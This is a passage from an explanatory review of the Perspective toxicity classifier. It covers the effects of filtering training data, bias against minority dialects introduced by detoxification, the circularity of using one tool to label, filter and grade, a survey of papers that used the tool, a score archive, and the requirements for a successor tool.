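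Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones. They also suggest that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A website could also rescore a fixed set of texts to detect when an update has changed the effect of its cut-off. *Whispering Experts* (2024) instead replaced Perspective with another classifier, because Jigsaw could change its model without notice.

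### Filtering before training

Developers can also try to prevent toxic output by removing high-scoring documents from the training data. Welbl and colleagues did this with C4, a large collection of web pages, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on what remained. The table shows the effect of each cut-off. The third column is the toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts, and the last is accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of how well a model uses a long passage.

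| Documents removed | Documents left | Toxicity probability | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 50.1% |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 48.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 43.9% |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 34.9% |

Only 0.6 percent of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, so nearly everything these filters removed was probably harmless. Their cut-offs were far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for content moderation. The model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted text about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

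In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested more usual cut-offs, from 0.3 to 0.95, and found the same kind of trade-off. Models trained on filtered data wrote less toxic text but did worse on other tasks. Documents with high toxicity scores also tended to be of higher quality, by the team's measures, than low-scoring ones, and books had the highest toxicity of any source. Filtering out high-scoring documents can therefore remove good writing along with abuse.

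Another approach keeps the documents and adds information about their toxicity, so that the model can learn to tell toxic text from harmless text. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) tested this with Perspective's scores, written either as numbers or as instructions in plain language. But if a harmless document gets a high score, the model still learns to treat it as toxic.

### What detoxification removed in 2021

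Two studies from 2021 examined who was disadvantaged by the lower toxicity scores. Both used models that are small and old by today's standards, so their figures describe the methods of that time.

Welbl and colleagues compared how well models trained on filtered and unfiltered data predicted different kinds of text. Filtering made prediction worse for every group they tested, but the decline was larger for text about women than about men, and larger for text about ethnic minorities than about European Americans. It was also larger for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Perspective's known biases are a likely explanation, since its false positives would have removed more of this text from the training data.

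*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic after its original training. It measured their effect on perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it generates text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

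Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English in the original model, and almost 400 times as high with the strongest setting of another method, GeDi. Crowd workers also found that the detoxified models were worse at continuing prompts in African American English and tended to change the subject.

Hartmann and colleagues cite the study by Xu and colleagues as evidence that filtering training data with Perspective removes minority voices, but the study didn't test that. Xu and colleagues used labels from Civil Comments to detoxify the models, and used Perspective only to sort tweets for the evaluation. Their result is evidence of a wider problem, because any method that relies on similar labels can inherit the same bias. Welbl's study is the better source on the effect of using Perspective as a filter.

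### When one tool labels, filters and grades

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective to filter the training data because it most closely matched the tool that would evaluate the model. That choice makes a good result easier to get but harder to interpret. If Perspective wrongly gives a harmless document about gay people a high toxicity score, the filter removes it. If the model later writes a similar sentence, it also gets a high score in the evaluation. A model that avoids the subject will therefore get a better result, and nothing in the process reveals the mistake.

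Hartmann and colleagues describe a longer version of this loop. Researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels for new classifiers and for methods that steer language models. They then tested these systems against Perspective or against benchmarks labelled with it. An error in the original scores could therefore count as a correct answer at every stage.

Such a measure can stop being useful as a model becomes less toxic. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 50 are toxic, and the grader flags 80 percent of toxic texts and 2 percent of harmless ones. It flags 40 toxic and 19 harmless texts. If detoxification leaves only 5 toxic texts, the grader flags 4 of those and about 20 harmless ones, so five in six flags are wrong. Removing the last 5 toxic texts would only lower the total from about 24 flags to 20. To lower it much further, the developer would have to stop the model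 from writing harmless texts that the grader wrongly flags.

Welbl and colleagues found this pattern when they asked people to rate the output. Their methods reduced toxicity in the raters' judgement, but after strong detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were not toxic. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2 percent of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1 percent for the unfiltered model. The filtered model didn't necessarily use the word more often, because it produced fewer high-scoring texts of other kinds.

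A second classifier provides only a partial check. When Welbl and colleagues filtered the model's output instead of its training data, they used a BERT classifier so that Perspective would not do both the filtering and the grading. But they had trained the classifier on Civil Comments, whose labels Jigsaw had collected. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) separated filtering from grading further by choosing training documents with a language model and a set of trigger phrases, and using Perspective only to grade the results.

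Nobody has measured how much the loop distorted the field as a whole. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers. Welbl's study shows that the loop can do damage, but also that people can detect it by reading a few hundred outputs.

### A decade of papers and an archive

To find out how researchers had used Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases and sorted 241 papers by their main use of it.

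| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to compare with other toxicity or hate speech detectors | 83 |
| Testing language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 used Perspective as a measuring tool rather than studying it. Even the comparisons with other detectors often provide little evidence of whether it measured toxicity well. If Jigsaw's own rating scheme produced the test labels, a good result shows mainly that Perspective had learned the scheme. The list of papers is probably incomplete, since following citations turned up 12 that the original search had missed.

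The review focuses on failures but warns against concluding that Perspective was worse than its rivals. Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, training data and bias tests, which made the faults unusually easy to find. No comparable evidence exists for closed competitors.

Hartmann and colleagues also built an archive before the closure. Between May and August 2026, they sent Perspective about 6.2 million texts from 77 datasets and obtained scores on all six production attributes for 5.9 million of them. The archive contains the scores and an identifier for each text, but not the texts, which researchers have to fetch from the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

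Perspective never published version numbers for its models, so the archive records the time of each request. It preserves scores from 2026, not those used in a 2019 paper. But it includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can compare the scores that the same sentences received in 2020, 2023 and 2026. They will not be able to score new text with Perspective after it closes, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparisons.

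### What a successor would need

The review sets out ten requirements for a replacement that researchers would control themselves. The most important for the problems in this section are these:

- Every version has a number that researchers can cite, so that they can repeat a measurement years later.
- The documentation states what the tool measures and where it stops being valid.
- The score reflects how far people agree about a text, not how confident the model is.
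- The developers test each language separately and publish the results.
- Outsiders can inspect the model, its training data and the instructions to raters.
- The tool is independent of what it evaluates, and nobody uses it both to label training data and to grade the models trained on that data.

The other recommendations are context as an input, a definition of toxicity developed with the people it affects, regular independent audits, and funding from more than one source.

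Jigsaw trained its model on agreement, but the scores still differed widely from the shares that researchers measured. A successor would have to check agreement on new text as well as train on it.

Until such a tool exists, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and downloadable classifiers whose versions don't change. Researchers who use a language model as the grader should publish its settings and instructions. This would make the measurement easier to repeat, but the measurement would still be circular if the same model had also labelled the training data.

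The review cites Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, as proof that a company can hand over research infrastructure instead of closing it. Meta started the platform and transferred it in 2022 to MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks. A toxicity service would also need people to keep labelling new text as slang and insults change, and research grants usually end before that work does. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what it would cost.
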